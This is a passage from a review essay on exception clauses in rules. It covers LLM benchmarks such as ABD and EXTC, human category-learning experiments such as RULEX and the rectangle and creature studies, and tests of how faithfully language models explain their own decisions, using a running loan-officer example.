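On average, though, longer clauses were less likely to survive. ABD's generator builds the worlds of each task around a reference clause, which is valid but not necessarily the best possible. On tasks that several models solved, Batzoglou found that 85% of clauses survived if they were as short as the reference or shorter, compared with 28% of longer ones. The same pattern appears within a single model's answers. In the fully observed tasks, 100% of GPT-5.4's valid clauses with fewer than 15 symbols survived, compared with 77% of those with 15 to 29 symbols and 15% of longer ones. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 98%, 62% and 50%.

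In a world of ten objects, a long clause can pick out individuals by their links without naming them. GPT-5.4 seems to have done this often. In the fully and partly observed tasks, more than half of its valid clauses made fewer exceptions than the reference clause did, and those clauses averaged 90 symbols.

The instructions are part of the problem. Their first priority is a valid clause, then the fewest exceptions, with clause length used only to break ties. A model that adds 50 symbols to remove one excess exception is therefore following the instructions. A score based on description length would have penalized the extra symbols.

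However, short clauses also tend to be broad, and broad clauses easily remain valid on new cases. At the extreme, a clause can repeat the main clause's own condition, like "unless the applicant's guarantor owns a home" in the toy example. Such a clause exempts every case the rule covers, so it can never be invalid, and the rule predicts nothing. ABD's restrictions allow this for all seven default rules. A program that wrote only such clauses would score 100% on both the prompt worlds and the fresh ones, ahead of all eleven models.

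Some of the surviving clauses were absorbing exceptions. In one fully observed task, Opus 4.6 exempted everything in the scope, which meant 34 objects in the ten prompt worlds, where 12 exceptions would have been enough, and another 25 in the five fresh worlds. Gemini 3's clause for the same task was more selective. In loan terms, it exempted only applicants with exactly one home-owning guarantor, and it failed in the three fresh worlds where that count was wrong. Batzoglou correctly labels Opus 4.6's clause "robust", but its precision of 12 in 34 is the base rate, so the clause is an absorbing exception. In one of the partial tasks, the only surviving clause came from GPT-4o, one of the weakest models, which had also exempted the whole scope.

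The counts of excess exceptions roughly indicate precision across the benchmark. When every fact is visible, the fewest possible exceptions is the number of true exceptions, which averages 1.27 per prompt world and 1.33 per fresh world. Adding the average excess for valid clauses in the fully observed tasks to these figures gives an estimate of the share of firings that hit a true exception, shown in the table.

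| Clause | Excess per prompt world | Approximate precision | Excess per fresh world | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference clause | 0.51 | 71% | 0.55 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.26 | 50% | 2.66 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 91% | 1.07 | 55% |

GPT-5.4's figure of 55% covers only the 18% of fully observed tasks in which its clause was valid on the fresh worlds. The models' figures are all approximate because the averages cover slightly different sets of tasks, and they may be too low because some unnecessary firings are on objects outside the scope, where an exception does no harm. Still, the drop for Opus 4.6 is large. At a precision of 33%, an exception that reversed the main clause's answer would cause two regressions for every fix.

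The reference clause's precision hardly changed between the two sets of worlds, which shows that models could have done better. The comparison favors the reference somewhat, because the generator only accepts fresh worlds in which the reference is valid and close to the minimum. ABD doesn't compare a clause's precision with the base rate in the scope, so it is unclear how many of the surviving clauses are predictive and how many are merely broad. Adding that comparison would require no new answers from the models.

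### How the fresh worlds differ from the prompt worlds

ABD's fresh worlds come from the same generator as its prompt worlds, but only the prompt worlds go through an extra step. The generator collects up to 30 rival clauses, including simple ones, shortcuts that models had used before and small variations on the reference. If a rival works about as well as the reference, the generator adds a world that defeats it. It repeats this until no such rivals are left, or discards the task. An ordinary test on new cases doesn't have this difference between the two sets, because a researcher shuffles one collection and sets part of it aside.

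The conference paper therefore describes the fresh worlds as "not an i.i.d. split", meaning that the two sets are not independent draws from the same source. (An appendix to the extended version calls them "a pure i.i.d. distributional test", which fits badly with the paper's account.) The percentages in the table shouldn't be read as the failure rates we would see with a random split of the worlds.

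It's hard to say whether the differences between the prompt worlds and the fresh worlds raise or lower the results. The prompt worlds are harder by design, and there are usually more of them, so a clause should be more likely to hold on the fresh worlds. GPT-4o did better on the fresh worlds in the fully observed tasks, where 17% of its clauses were valid, compared with 9% on the prompt worlds. If the fresh worlds are easier, the drops in validity for the stronger models understate the problem.

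But the extra step can also leave the model with less information than the number of worlds suggests. In a skeptical task that Batzoglou prints in full, four of the five prompt worlds differ from one another in only a few links, so the prompt gives the model closer to two worlds' worth of information than five. If many skeptical tasks are like this one, near-duplicates may help explain why so many skeptical clauses failed on worlds that were really new.

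### Fifty rounds of repair

In ABD, a model gets one attempt, whereas people usually revise a rule as they find counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models revise definitions this way, a common exercise in philosophy. They started with short definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, such as a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun. Another copy rewrote the definition to handle that case, and the cycle repeated. The instructions prohibited repairing a definition by merely listing exceptions.

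In the longest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95 and came to look like a list of special cases. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the definitions' accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, and its ratings rose modestly over the first two rounds, then levelled off. Opus 4.5 also judged whether each counterexample was real, and the share it accepted fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end.

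One explanation for that fall is that the models kept producing counterexamples because the instructions asked for one every round, and other copies kept repairing definitions that hadn't failed. By the end, about nine in ten repairs responded to a false counterexample. Better definitions would also leave fewer counterexamples to find, but that explanation is less likely because the definitions' accuracy ratings should then have kept rising too.

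One definition of "neighbor" required living close by, and a model generated the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbor might live two miles away. All the raters rejected it, since two miles can be close in the country. Adding a clause about rural distances would have lengthened the definition without correcting any error.

Repairs also undid one another. Drucker and Mahowald tracked the individual requirements in definitions that Opus 4.5 both wrote and attacked over 10 rounds. In the definition of "expert", the requirement to understand principles, and not just know facts, was added or removed about four times per run. Showing the model all the earlier counterexamples and repairs didn't improve its new counterexamples, of which 35% were valid, compared with 36% when it saw only the current definition. The procedure never required a new definition to handle the old counterexamples.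 Builders of ripple-down rules check this after every change, and doing so here would probably have caught some of the reversals.

#### How far to trust the ratings

Opus 4.5 accepted more counterexamples than human judges did. It accepted 60% of a set of 60 from early rounds, while Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus 4.5, the person rejected the counterexample. The 48% and 9% are therefore probably too high by human standards, as Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge.

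People didn't agree with one another very well either. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of human raters and was 0.42 between Opus 4.5 and the human majority. One counterexample depended on whether children's make-believe with no fixed rules is a game. Four of the five people said it wasn't, while Opus 4.5 said it was, citing how developmental psychologists use the word. For a concept like this, there may be no settled right answer for an exception to predict.

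The word counts show that repeated repair made the definitions much longer, but the evidence that it stopped making them more accurate is weaker. That evidence comes only from Opus 4.5, which rated each definition after reading it. Nobody used the definitions to classify new cases. A rater might mark down a 95-word definition because it is tiresome to read, or might not notice that it now handles a few more cases correctly. A direct test would collect perhaps 100 situations that people agree are or aren't lies, withhold them from the models repairing the definitions, and have an applier classify them using each version of the definition.

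### Exceptions written from false positives

Another way to restrain repairs is to keep only those that help on cases they weren't written for. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, do this in the first stage of EXTC, a system that learns a rulebook for classifying long documents. They tested how well EXTC predicts whether a contract supports a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper given its reviews, and whether a hospital would readmit a patient.

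The rulebook starts empty, and each of six rounds has four steps:

1. A model applies each current rule, one at a time, to 30 training documents.
2. When a rule fires on a document it shouldn't, a second model reads the document and proposes exceptions. The second model then rewrites the rule to include them.
3. When no rule fires and the default answer is wrong, the second model writes a new rule.
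4. A program adds the new and rewritten rules to a pool that still contains all the old ones. It then searches the pool for the set of up to eight rules that scores best on 400 validation documents, minus a small penalty for each rule.

The Counterexample Game lacked the fourth step, which compares a rewritten rule with its earlier version on documents that prompted neither. If the new exceptions cover only the false positives they came from, the rewritten rule will score no better than the old one. Because of the penalty, adding a rule must also raise macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

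However, the program reuses the same 400 validation documents to choose among all the candidates in all six rounds, so it will select some exceptions that score well only by luck. Zhou and colleagues therefore report results on separate test documents, shown here for GPT-4.1 mini with and without the rulebook.

| Task | Macro-F1 without rulebook | Macro-F1 with rulebook | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
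| Contracts | 74.3% | 79.0% | 5 |
| Paper reviews | 78.9% | 79.5% | 2 |
| Hospital readmission | 51.7% | 59.7% | 4 |

The gains on contracts and readmissions are too large to be due to chance, but the gain on reviews could easily be due to chance. The rulebook also helped in the next stage, where a small model learned from explanations that a larger one had written. When Zhou and colleagues removed the rulebook from the larger model's prompt, the small model's macro-F1 fell by 1.8 to 5.3 points. After a further stage of training by trial and error, the drop was 0.5 to 4.5 points.

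These experiments remove the whole rulebook, never just the exceptions, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the exceptions. LEDGER, which also has a model write exceptions after seeing a classifier's errors, at least counts fixes and regressions for each rule on its training data.

#### Five exceptions that passed as a bundle

The learned rules give some reason to doubt that their exceptions predict new cases. One rule predicts readmission for patients with active cancer or transplant complications, and several of its five exceptions closely resemble patients in the rule's own examples. One exception covers people admitted for another problem while their cancer is stable, and it mentions intestinal bleeding, anemia, falls and dizziness on standing. One of the examples describes a man with stable prostate cancer whose admission involved all four. Another exception covers old transplants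 with mild kidney injury that doctors manage conservatively, and another example describes a patient with an old transplant and mild kidney injury.

These exceptions may still predict new cases, since many patients have stable cancer and a separate illness. But the validation step tested the rule as a whole, so the rule could have done well because of one useful exception, even if four others only describe past patients. Counting how many test patients meet each exception's condition would be a quick first check.

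The rule for paper reviews predicts rejection when reviewers raise certain kinds of criticism, but its title, "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", describes its exceptions. One exception applies when the discussion is "mixed-to-positive" overall, and those applying the rule could easily disagree about whether a set of reviews fits that description.

The choice of applier affects these results. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, to learn and apply the rulebook, macro-F1 fell from 66.8% to 64.0% on contracts and from 70.7% to 68.1% on reviews, though it rose from 51.7% to 56.1% on readmissions. They conclude that a model of this size isn't capable enough to optimize prompts for such complex documents.

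Zhou and colleagues illustrate the value of exceptions with a patient who went home to wait for biopsy results after a scan showed spots that might be cancer. GPT-4.1 mini, without the rulebook, predicted readmission. The fully trained small model correctly predicted no readmission, reasoning that nobody had confirmed a cancer or begun intensive treatment, which matches an exception in the rulebook. But by then the small model no longer had the rulebook in its prompt, so the match doesn't prove that it learned this from the exception. This is also a single case that the researchers picked as an illustration.

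A better test would be simple to run, because EXTC applies its rules one at a time. Someone could delete the exceptions from each of the 11 rules, apply the shortened rules to the test documents, and count the fixes and regressions that the exceptions produced. That would take about 16,000 calls to GPT-4.1 mini. Deleting the exceptions one by one would take several times as many calls, but it would show which of the cancer rule's five exceptions are worth keeping.

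## How people learn, state and extend exceptions

People also form exceptions from cases they remember. A loan officer who remembers that Novak had a new job and defaulted may become wary of everyone with a new job, or only of Novak. Psychologists study this by teaching people categories with exceptions and then showing them new items. They have less often tested the exceptions people state in words.

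### A rule first, then its exceptions

RULEX ("rule-plus-exception") is a model of how people learn to sort things into categories. Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, tested it on 227 students who learned which of two planets each drawn rocket came from. The rockets' wings, nose, porthole and tail each came in two shapes, and no single feature always identified the right planet.

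Navarro (2005), in *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning*, divides the learning process into four searches:

1. Look for a perfect rule based on one feature, such as "wide wings mean planet A". Drop the rule at its first error and try another feature.
2. If every feature fails, look for an imperfect rule. The learner keeps a rule on trial while it is right more than about 60% of the time, and adopts it permanently if it then meets a stricter standard.
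3. Look for a rule that combines two features. Some learners do this before the second search.
4. After adopting a rule, look for exceptions. When a rocket contradicts the rule, the learner may store some or all of its features together with the right answer.

To classify a rocket, the learner checks the stored exceptions first and then the rule.

How far an exception extends depends on which features the learner stores. Suppose the rule is that wide wings mean planet A and narrow wings mean planet B. Then a rocket from planet A appears with narrow wings, a pointed nose, a round porthole and a long tail. In RULEX, the learner always stores the feature that made the rule fail, which is the narrow wings, and stores each of the others by chance. The table gives four possible results, using the combinations of features in the experiment.

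| Features stored for the exception | Other training rockets it fires on | New rockets it fires on | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wings, pointed nose | one, from planet B | two | dropped after an error |
| Narrow wings, round porthole, long tail | none | one | kept |
| Narrow wings, pointed nose, long tail | none | one | kept |
| All four | none | none | kept |

The exception with all four features works like the officer's list of names. Each of the two exceptions with three features predicts the answer for one new rocket. A new rocket therefore gets a stored exception's answer only if it has every feature stored for that exception; otherwise, it gets the rule's answer.

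In RULEX, the standard for keeping an exception is much stricter than the standard for keeping a rule. The learner can keep the rule about wings even though it is wrong about two of the nine training rockets, but discards an exception after one error. An officer who learned this way would drop the six-month clause the first time someone in a new job repaid, even if the clause had a precision of 60%.

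An exact match makes less sense for features that vary by degree. In Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, similarity to stored exceptions decides whether the learner uses them. With one stored exception, the probability of using it is

s / (s + v), where s = e^(−κd)

Here d is the perceived distance between the new item and the exception, κ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and v controls how readily the learner uses exceptions. For ellipses that varied in shape and brightness, the best-fitting values were κ = 2.44 and v = 0.17. With those values, the learner would use the exception 85% of the time for an exact repeat, 34% for an ellipse one unit away and 4% for an ellipse two units away.

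#### What the rocket answers reveal

After training, the students classified seven new rockets. Three of the 128 possible patterns of answers stood out. Two of them followed a single-feature rule on all seven rockets, so any exceptions these students had stored did not affect their answers. Palmeri and Nosofsky attribute the third pattern to students who compared each new rocket with the ones they remembered. RULEX predicted the two rule-based patterns well but produced the third too rarely.

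Students would also produce exactly the third pattern if they used the rule about wings and stored both of its exceptions without the nose. So someone who applies a general exception can give the same answers as someone who compares cases. The rule-based patterns are ambiguous too, because a model without rules can reproduce them if it allows for different people paying attention to different features.

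### New cases closest to a known exception

Models without rules are usually exemplar models, in which people store individual examples and give a new item the category of the examples it most resembles. Under these models, a known exception should affect people's answers about similar items.

Erickson and Kruschke (1996), in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions*, tested how people extend a rule and its exceptions to new items. The items varied along two dimensions. A simple rule about one dimension classified most of them, and two exceptions had their own category labels. Training left out the most extreme values on both dimensions. When people later saw items with those values, they followed the rule even for items that were most similar to an exception. The exemplar model ALCOVE could not reproduce this result, but a hybrid model that combined rules with remembered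 examples could.

Erickson and Kruschke published a fuller version in 1998, in which people classified rectangles by height and the position of a line inside them. Two of the new rectangles were equally far from the rule's boundary, but only one was close to an exception. People gave the exception's label to the close one 11% of the time and to the other 10% of the time, so being near the exception made almost no difference.

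However, the display may have encouraged people to follow the rule. It included printed numbers for the height and the line's position, which people could have treated as part of each rectangle. Researchers who defended exemplar models repeated the experiment without the numbers. Of 156 students, 96 learned the categories well enough for the analysis. They did extend the exception to similar items, giving its label to the close rectangle 34% of the time and to the other only 4% of the time.

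In 2002, Erickson and Kruschke reported that people had again followed the rule near exceptions. Rodrigues and Murre replied in 2007 with an exemplar model in which each remembered example could have its own range of influence. An exception could affect only very similar items, while an ordinary example affected items further away. The model could produce rule-like answers, but only if very small differences in evidence between the categories could decide the choice. *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) reports a further experiment in which people again followed the rule near exceptions. Rodrigues and Murre's model did not account for the results, which a hybrid model described better. This is good evidence against their model, though another exemplar model might still succeed.

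The dispute is about how remembering Novak affects the loan officer's later decisions. If the memory generalizes by similarity, the officer will become wary of people who resemble Novak, even those who have held their jobs for years. If the rule still applies to people who closely resemble Novak, the memory will affect only decisions about Novak. In neither case has the officer learned the six-month clause, which depends only on how long someone has held a job.

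The rectangle experiments can't show whether people would learn a clause like that, because each exception was an isolated item. Participants had no indication of what other cases it might represent, so it was reasonable for them to follow the rule elsewhere.

#### Exceptions with features of their own

In *Developmental Differences in the Status of Category Exceptions*, Savic, Blanco and Sloutsky (2018) taught 47 adults and 28 four-year-olds to recognise two kinds of imaginary creature, Momos and Lulus. Each kind had one exceptional member whose features, including its hands, appeared on no other creature. The adults classified these exceptions correctly 85% of the time, compared with 91% for regular creatures.

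The participants then classified new creatures with some features covered. Adding the exceptional Momo's hands to a creature that otherwise looked like a regular Momo made no difference to the adults' accuracy, but adding a regular Momo's hands to one that otherwise looked like the exceptional Momo improved it. Both kinds of hands improved the children's accuracy.

The adults had therefore learned the exceptions but gave the exceptions' features less weight in new combinations. The training may have caused this, because the instructions said that all Momos had a certain kind of hands, and 30 of the 42 training trials showed regular creatures. Someone who had seen exceptions as often as regular creatures might have relied more on the exceptions' features.

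### Asking people to explain

In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo gave some people exceptions that shared an obvious feature, and asked everyone to describe the patterns they had found. For the first experiment, they recruited 443 adults online, then excluded 124 who failed attention or memory checks or left questions blank.

The participants studied eight imaginary creatures, four of which ate flies and four of which ate crabs. Two rules could help predict what a creature ate. The easier one to notice, which Kon and Lombrozo call the 75% rule, was that land creatures ate flies and water creatures ate crabs. It was right for six of the eight. The subtler rule was that creatures whose snouts pointed up ate flies and those whose snouts pointed down ate crabs, and it had no exceptions.

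The two exceptions to the 75% rule had nothing useful in common for some participants, but for others both were newborns, coloured green and pictured with eggs in a nest. This second group could get all eight creatures right by adding "except newborns, which eat the opposite" to the rule. Kon and Lombrozo also asked some people to explain why each creature ate its food, and others only to write down their thoughts. Everyone then listed all the patterns they had noticed, including imperfect ones, and the researchers coded these free-text answers. The table shows how many people reported the 75% rule.

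| Exceptions and task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common, write thoughts | 46% | 32% |
| Nothing in common, explain | 51% | 36% |
| Newborns, write thoughts | 63% | 59% |
| Newborns, explain | 69% | 61% |

People reported the 75% rule more often when its exceptions were predictable. The difference was statistically significant in the first experiment but not quite in the second. Predictable exceptions also made the 75% rule seem better. On a seven-point scale, people rated it 2.39 points below the snout rule when the exceptions had nothing in common, but only 1.22 points below when the exceptions were newborns.

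#### Whether perfect prediction is enough

In the first experiment, people asked to explain found the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts, and the analysis detected no clear reduction in this effect when the exceptions were newborns. People who noticed that the exceptions were newborns would have had little reason to keep looking for the snout rule if they only wanted to predict correctly. Kon and Lombrozo conclude that people who explain want a simple pattern without exceptions, even when a rule with exceptions would predict every case.

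The evidence for this is fairly weak. In the first experiment, explaining had no significant effect among participants who saw newborn exceptions, and Kon and Lombrozo describe the experiment as somewhat inconclusive. They therefore ran a second, in which people predicted each creature's food, learned the answer, and went through all eight creatures twice. They recruited 164 people and excluded 61. Explaining again increased reports of the snout rule overall, but not significantly among those who saw newborns. The overall effect also disappeared when they included the people who had failed the checks.

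The second experiment did test predictions, but only on creatures people had already seen. Kon and Lombrozo looked at 45 people who had reported the 75% rule and not the snout rule. On the second pass, they got an average of 1.39 of the two exceptions right when both were newborns, and 0.53 when the two had nothing in common. Guessing would give an average of 1. The shared feature helped, but someone could have done well by remembering two green creatures from the first pass.

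Neither experiment used new creatures to test the exceptions people stated. The coders recorded whether people mentioned the 75% rule or the snout rule, so the percentages don't show how many people stated an exception about newborns. A better test would show people an adult and a newborn they hadn't seen before, both on land with their snouts hidden. Someone who had learned the general exception should answer "flies" for the adult and "crabs" for the newborn.

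#### When no perfect rule exists

Looking for a perfect rule helped with these creatures because one existed. A bank probably has no equivalent of the snout rule, because even the best description of its borrowers will have exceptions. Kon and Lombrozo note that in other studies, asking learners to explain sometimes made them learn less well. Unavoidable exceptions could plausibly cause this. A learner might reject every imperfect rule and never settle on a useful main clause, or might be so determined to find a broad pattern that they ignore the cases that contradict it.

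Asking for explanations may also change the rule a coder is trying to record. An officer who has to explain every loan while learning the job may state a rule with fewer exceptions than they otherwise would have. The coder can avoid this by writing down the officer's rule before asking for reasons.

### Meeting exceptions early or late

In RULEX, people learn a rule before its exceptions, but people can learn the exceptions first when the same ones keep recurring. Kruschke and Erickson (1994), in *Learning of rules that have high-frequency exceptions*, taught 70 students to classify rectangles. Each block of 22 trials included 12 different rectangles that followed a rule. The other 10 trials showed four exceptions, which appeared once, twice, three times and four times. Forty-nine students mastered the exceptions before the rule, and students learned the more frequent exceptions better. Similarly,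 if Novak applied for a loan every week, an officer might learn to refuse Novak before learning the general rule for approving loans.

Teachers can also control when learners first see exceptions. In *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding* (Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack, 2021), people learned to classify flowers, most of which followed a rule. One group saw exceptions from the first block of training and the other from the second. The group that saw exceptions later classified them more accurately.

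Song, Printzlau and colleagues (2026), in *Category learning in adults but not children benefits from delayed introduction*, compared adults with children aged seven to nine. Adults did better on exceptions when they first saw many items that followed the rule. The children as a group did not, although the older ones did. Song and colleagues suggest that adults notice a violation more easily once they know the rule well, and that the brain pathways needed for learning exceptions mature later than those for learning regularities.

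These findings suggest that a bank should show trainee loan officers plenty of ordinary loans before the surprising defaults. It would also need to test them on new borrowers, because they could get better at the exceptions they have studied just by memorising them.

### Remembering an exception and predicting with it

According to *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning*, people tend to classify rule-following items more accurately than exceptions, but are better at recognising exceptions when asked which items they have seen before. This is probably because people can classify an ordinary item from the one feature in the rule, but have to take in an exception's other features too.

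This advantage may depend on the kind of exception. In the first of two experiments in *Peculiarity doesn't trump ordinarity*, people remembered exceptions no better than regular items. In the second, both children and adults remembered the features of regular items better than those of exceptions. The paper suggests that earlier studies found an advantage because their exceptions required people to memorise whole combinations of features.

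Even when the advantage is real, it is not evidence that people can predict new exceptions. Recognising an old case can depend on details that have to be ignored to predict a new one. An officer has to distinguish Novak's file from the file of another clerk who started work four months ago in order to recognise it, but has to treat the two files alike when applying the six-month clause. In the rocket example, a learner who stores all four features of the exception can recognise that rocket perfectly, but the stored exception will never apply to a new one. A learner who forgets the nose might mistake a new rocket for the old one, but has an exception that can be tested on new rockets.

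## Testing an exception against the speaker's own later decisions

A coder can also test the loan officer's exception without waiting to see who repays, by comparing it with what the officer decides next.

An exception clause is faithful if an observer who knows the main clause predicts the speaker's decisions on new cases better when also told the exception. A speaker may state an unfaithful exception without lying, because people can sincerely believe in a rule they don't follow.

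### Running the test

1. Collect decisions. The officer approves or refuses 100 applications. A few weeks later, the coder slips 40 of them into another batch under new names, to see how often the officer makes the same decision again.
2. Ask the officer for the rule behind the decisions, including any exceptions.
3. Freeze the wording before the officer sees anything new.
4. Present new applications in matched pairs that differ only in whether the job is new. The officer should see the two files far apart and in random order, because two nearly identical files side by side would give away the purpose of the test.
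5. Have one group of observers predict the officer's decisions from the main clause alone, and another group from the main clause and the exception.

Unlike in a test against defaults, the coder can invent these applicants, because the officer can still decide whether to lend to them.

Suppose the coder writes 50 pairs, all with incomes above 40,000. The officer approves 46 of the 50 applicants in settled jobs and refuses 35 of the 50 in new ones. If the observers apply the rule literally, they get these results:

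| Observers have | Right about settled jobs | Right about new jobs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main clause only | 46 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 61% |
| Main clause and six-month clause | 46 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 81% |

The exception is faithful, since it raises accuracy from 30% to 70% on the cases where it applies. The overall gain in accuracy would shrink from 20 percentage points to 0.8 if only 2% of the applicants were in new jobs.

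Human observers bring their own expectations. Many people would guess that a bank is wary of new jobs, so they may learn little from an accurate exception. The coder can measure how well the clause matches the officer's decisions by using a program that applies it literally, and can use human observers to measure how much a listener learns from it. Observers may also predict what they think the officer should do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, guarded against this by telling people to predict a "robot's" answer rather than give their own.

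Stating the rule can change the decisions, too. An officer who has just written "refuse people in new jobs" may start doing so. To detect this, the coder can ask a random half of the bank's officers for their rules, then give everyone the same new applications. If the officers who stated the exception refuse more people in new jobs than they did before, and the other officers don't, asking for the rule probably caused the change. With a language model, the coder should present each new application in a fresh session that doesn't contain the rule, because otherwise the test measures whether the model can follow a rule in its prompt.

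### The ceiling set by inconsistency

No account of the officer can predict decisions that the officer would not repeat. Suppose the repeated applications show that the officer makes the same decision 80% of the time. Assume that the officer has one underlying choice for each application and departs from it with probability e. Assume also that e is the same for every application, whether the underlying choice is to approve or refuse, and that errors are independent. Two decisions on the same application then match if both follow the underlying choice or both depart from it:

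(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

This simplifies to e² − e + 0.1 = 0, so

e = (1 − √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.113

(The equation's other solution, 0.887, would mean that the officer usually acts against the underlying choice.) Even a perfect account of the underlying choice will therefore match only about 89% (1 − 0.113) of the officer's decisions. In the example above, the exception raised observers' accuracy from 61% to 81%, which is 20 of the 28 points available.

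The ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in difficult cases. An officer who always gives the same answer on 60% of applications, and in effect tosses a coin for the rest, also repeats 80% of decisions. No account could be expected to match more than 80% of the officer's decisions.

| Decisions repeated | Ceiling if errors are equally likely on every case | Ceiling if some decisions are fixed and the rest are coin tosses |
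|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 60% | 72% | 60% |

Exceptions often concern difficult cases, so the coder should measure the officer's consistency separately for cases where the exception applies. If the officer repeats only 60% of decisions about people in new jobs, and the six-month clause predicts 70% of those decisions correctly, the clause is nearly as accurate as any account could be.

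The coder can raise the ceiling by collecting several decisions on each application and predicting the majority. With three decisions and the error rate of 0.113, a perfect account would match the majority about 96% of the time. Collecting repeated decisions is tedious for an officer but takes little effort with a language model.

### Two tests of models' explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, applied this kind of test to 18 language models. Each model read a short record, then made and explained a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an employee with a given age, salary and commute would soon leave the company. Five other models then predicted its answer to a second record that differed in one or two features. Seven collections of records supplied 1,000 pairs each.

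The main measure is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions of GPT-5.2's answers from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of the errors. Across the 18 models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. Inconsistency in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. Qwen3-32B's explanations removed 36% of errors, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed 78%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 35% and 91%.

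Some of the improvement came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. Without an explanation, Qwen3-32B as the observer wrongly predicted a different answer in 39% of the pairs where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. An exception has to identify the condition that would change the answer, but an explanation can correct this tendency without doing so. Much of the benefit didn't depend on self-knowledge. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33% of the errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations.

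Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. One of these explanations seems to be missing an exception. In a trolley problem, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. Each model answered each question only once, so one reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

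*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a second test, which found no such benefit. An investigator model looked for unexpected behaviour in answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

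Observers had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was 15 points or less. Repeating each prompt keeps random variation from deciding the result, but leaving out edits that fell between these thresholds makes the test easier.

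Explanations by two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, did not improve the predictions of five observers of varying ability. After the two models had trained on the investigator's reports, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. Training the models to answer yes or no to "would this edit change your behaviour?" worked better. Both then predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on records of the other's behaviour, they predicted it as well as the other model did itself, so there was no sign that the training drew on private self-knowledge.

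Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two papers may disagree because one used structured records and the other odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Loan applications resemble the records, but exceptions are about unusual cases, so neither result clearly applies to exceptions. The effect of explanations also depended on the observer in Hong and Roth's experiment, where models' explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by 15. Which follow-up questions showed the largest gains, such as those that changed "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", also varied by observer.

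*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Would This Change Your Answer?* both score whole explanations and don't score exceptions separately, so a model could get the same figures with good main clauses and useless exceptions. To score the exceptions, a researcher could select explanations that contain an "unless" clause and compare observers' predictions with and without that clause, using pairs of cases where only one meets its condition.

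### Policies people state and policies their decisions reveal

Psychologists have compared people's accounts of their judgements with their actual judgements since at least the 1960s. They usually ask each person for many judgements, fit a statistical model to them, and check whether the person's description gives each factor the same weight as the model does.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies. The first broker had chosen the 11 factors that described each company and given an elaborate rationale for every one, but only six individually had a significant effect on his ratings. Afterwards, both brokers divided 100 points among the factors to show how much each had influenced them. The first broker's points closely matched one statistical measure of influence and the second broker's matched it less well, but both were far off on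 another measure. Slovic preferred the measure that matched better, partly on the grounds that experts should have some insight into their own judgements, which is circular reasoning if the aim is to find out whether they have that insight.

Slovic also looked for cases where the effect of one factor depended on another, which is how an exception would appear in the ratings. The first broker preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling but a low one when they were rising. His rule would be "prefer a high yield, unless profit margins are rising". Patterns like this explained 7% of the variation in his ratings and 5% in the other broker's, while the individual factors explained 72% and 80%. But when Slovic measured how far each effect moved the average rating, the patterns made up 27% and 19% of the total. These shares are larger because the first calculation squares the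 effects, which makes small ones look even smaller.

Some of the patterns may be accidental. Eleven factors form 55 pairs, so with the usual 5% threshold two or three would look significant by chance, and Slovic found five or six for each broker. Two pairs appeared for both brokers in almost the same form, which is much less likely to be chance. The study doesn't show whether the brokers knew about their exceptions. They couldn't state an exception by dividing up points, and the first broker explained the dividend pattern only after Slovic had shown him a graph of it.

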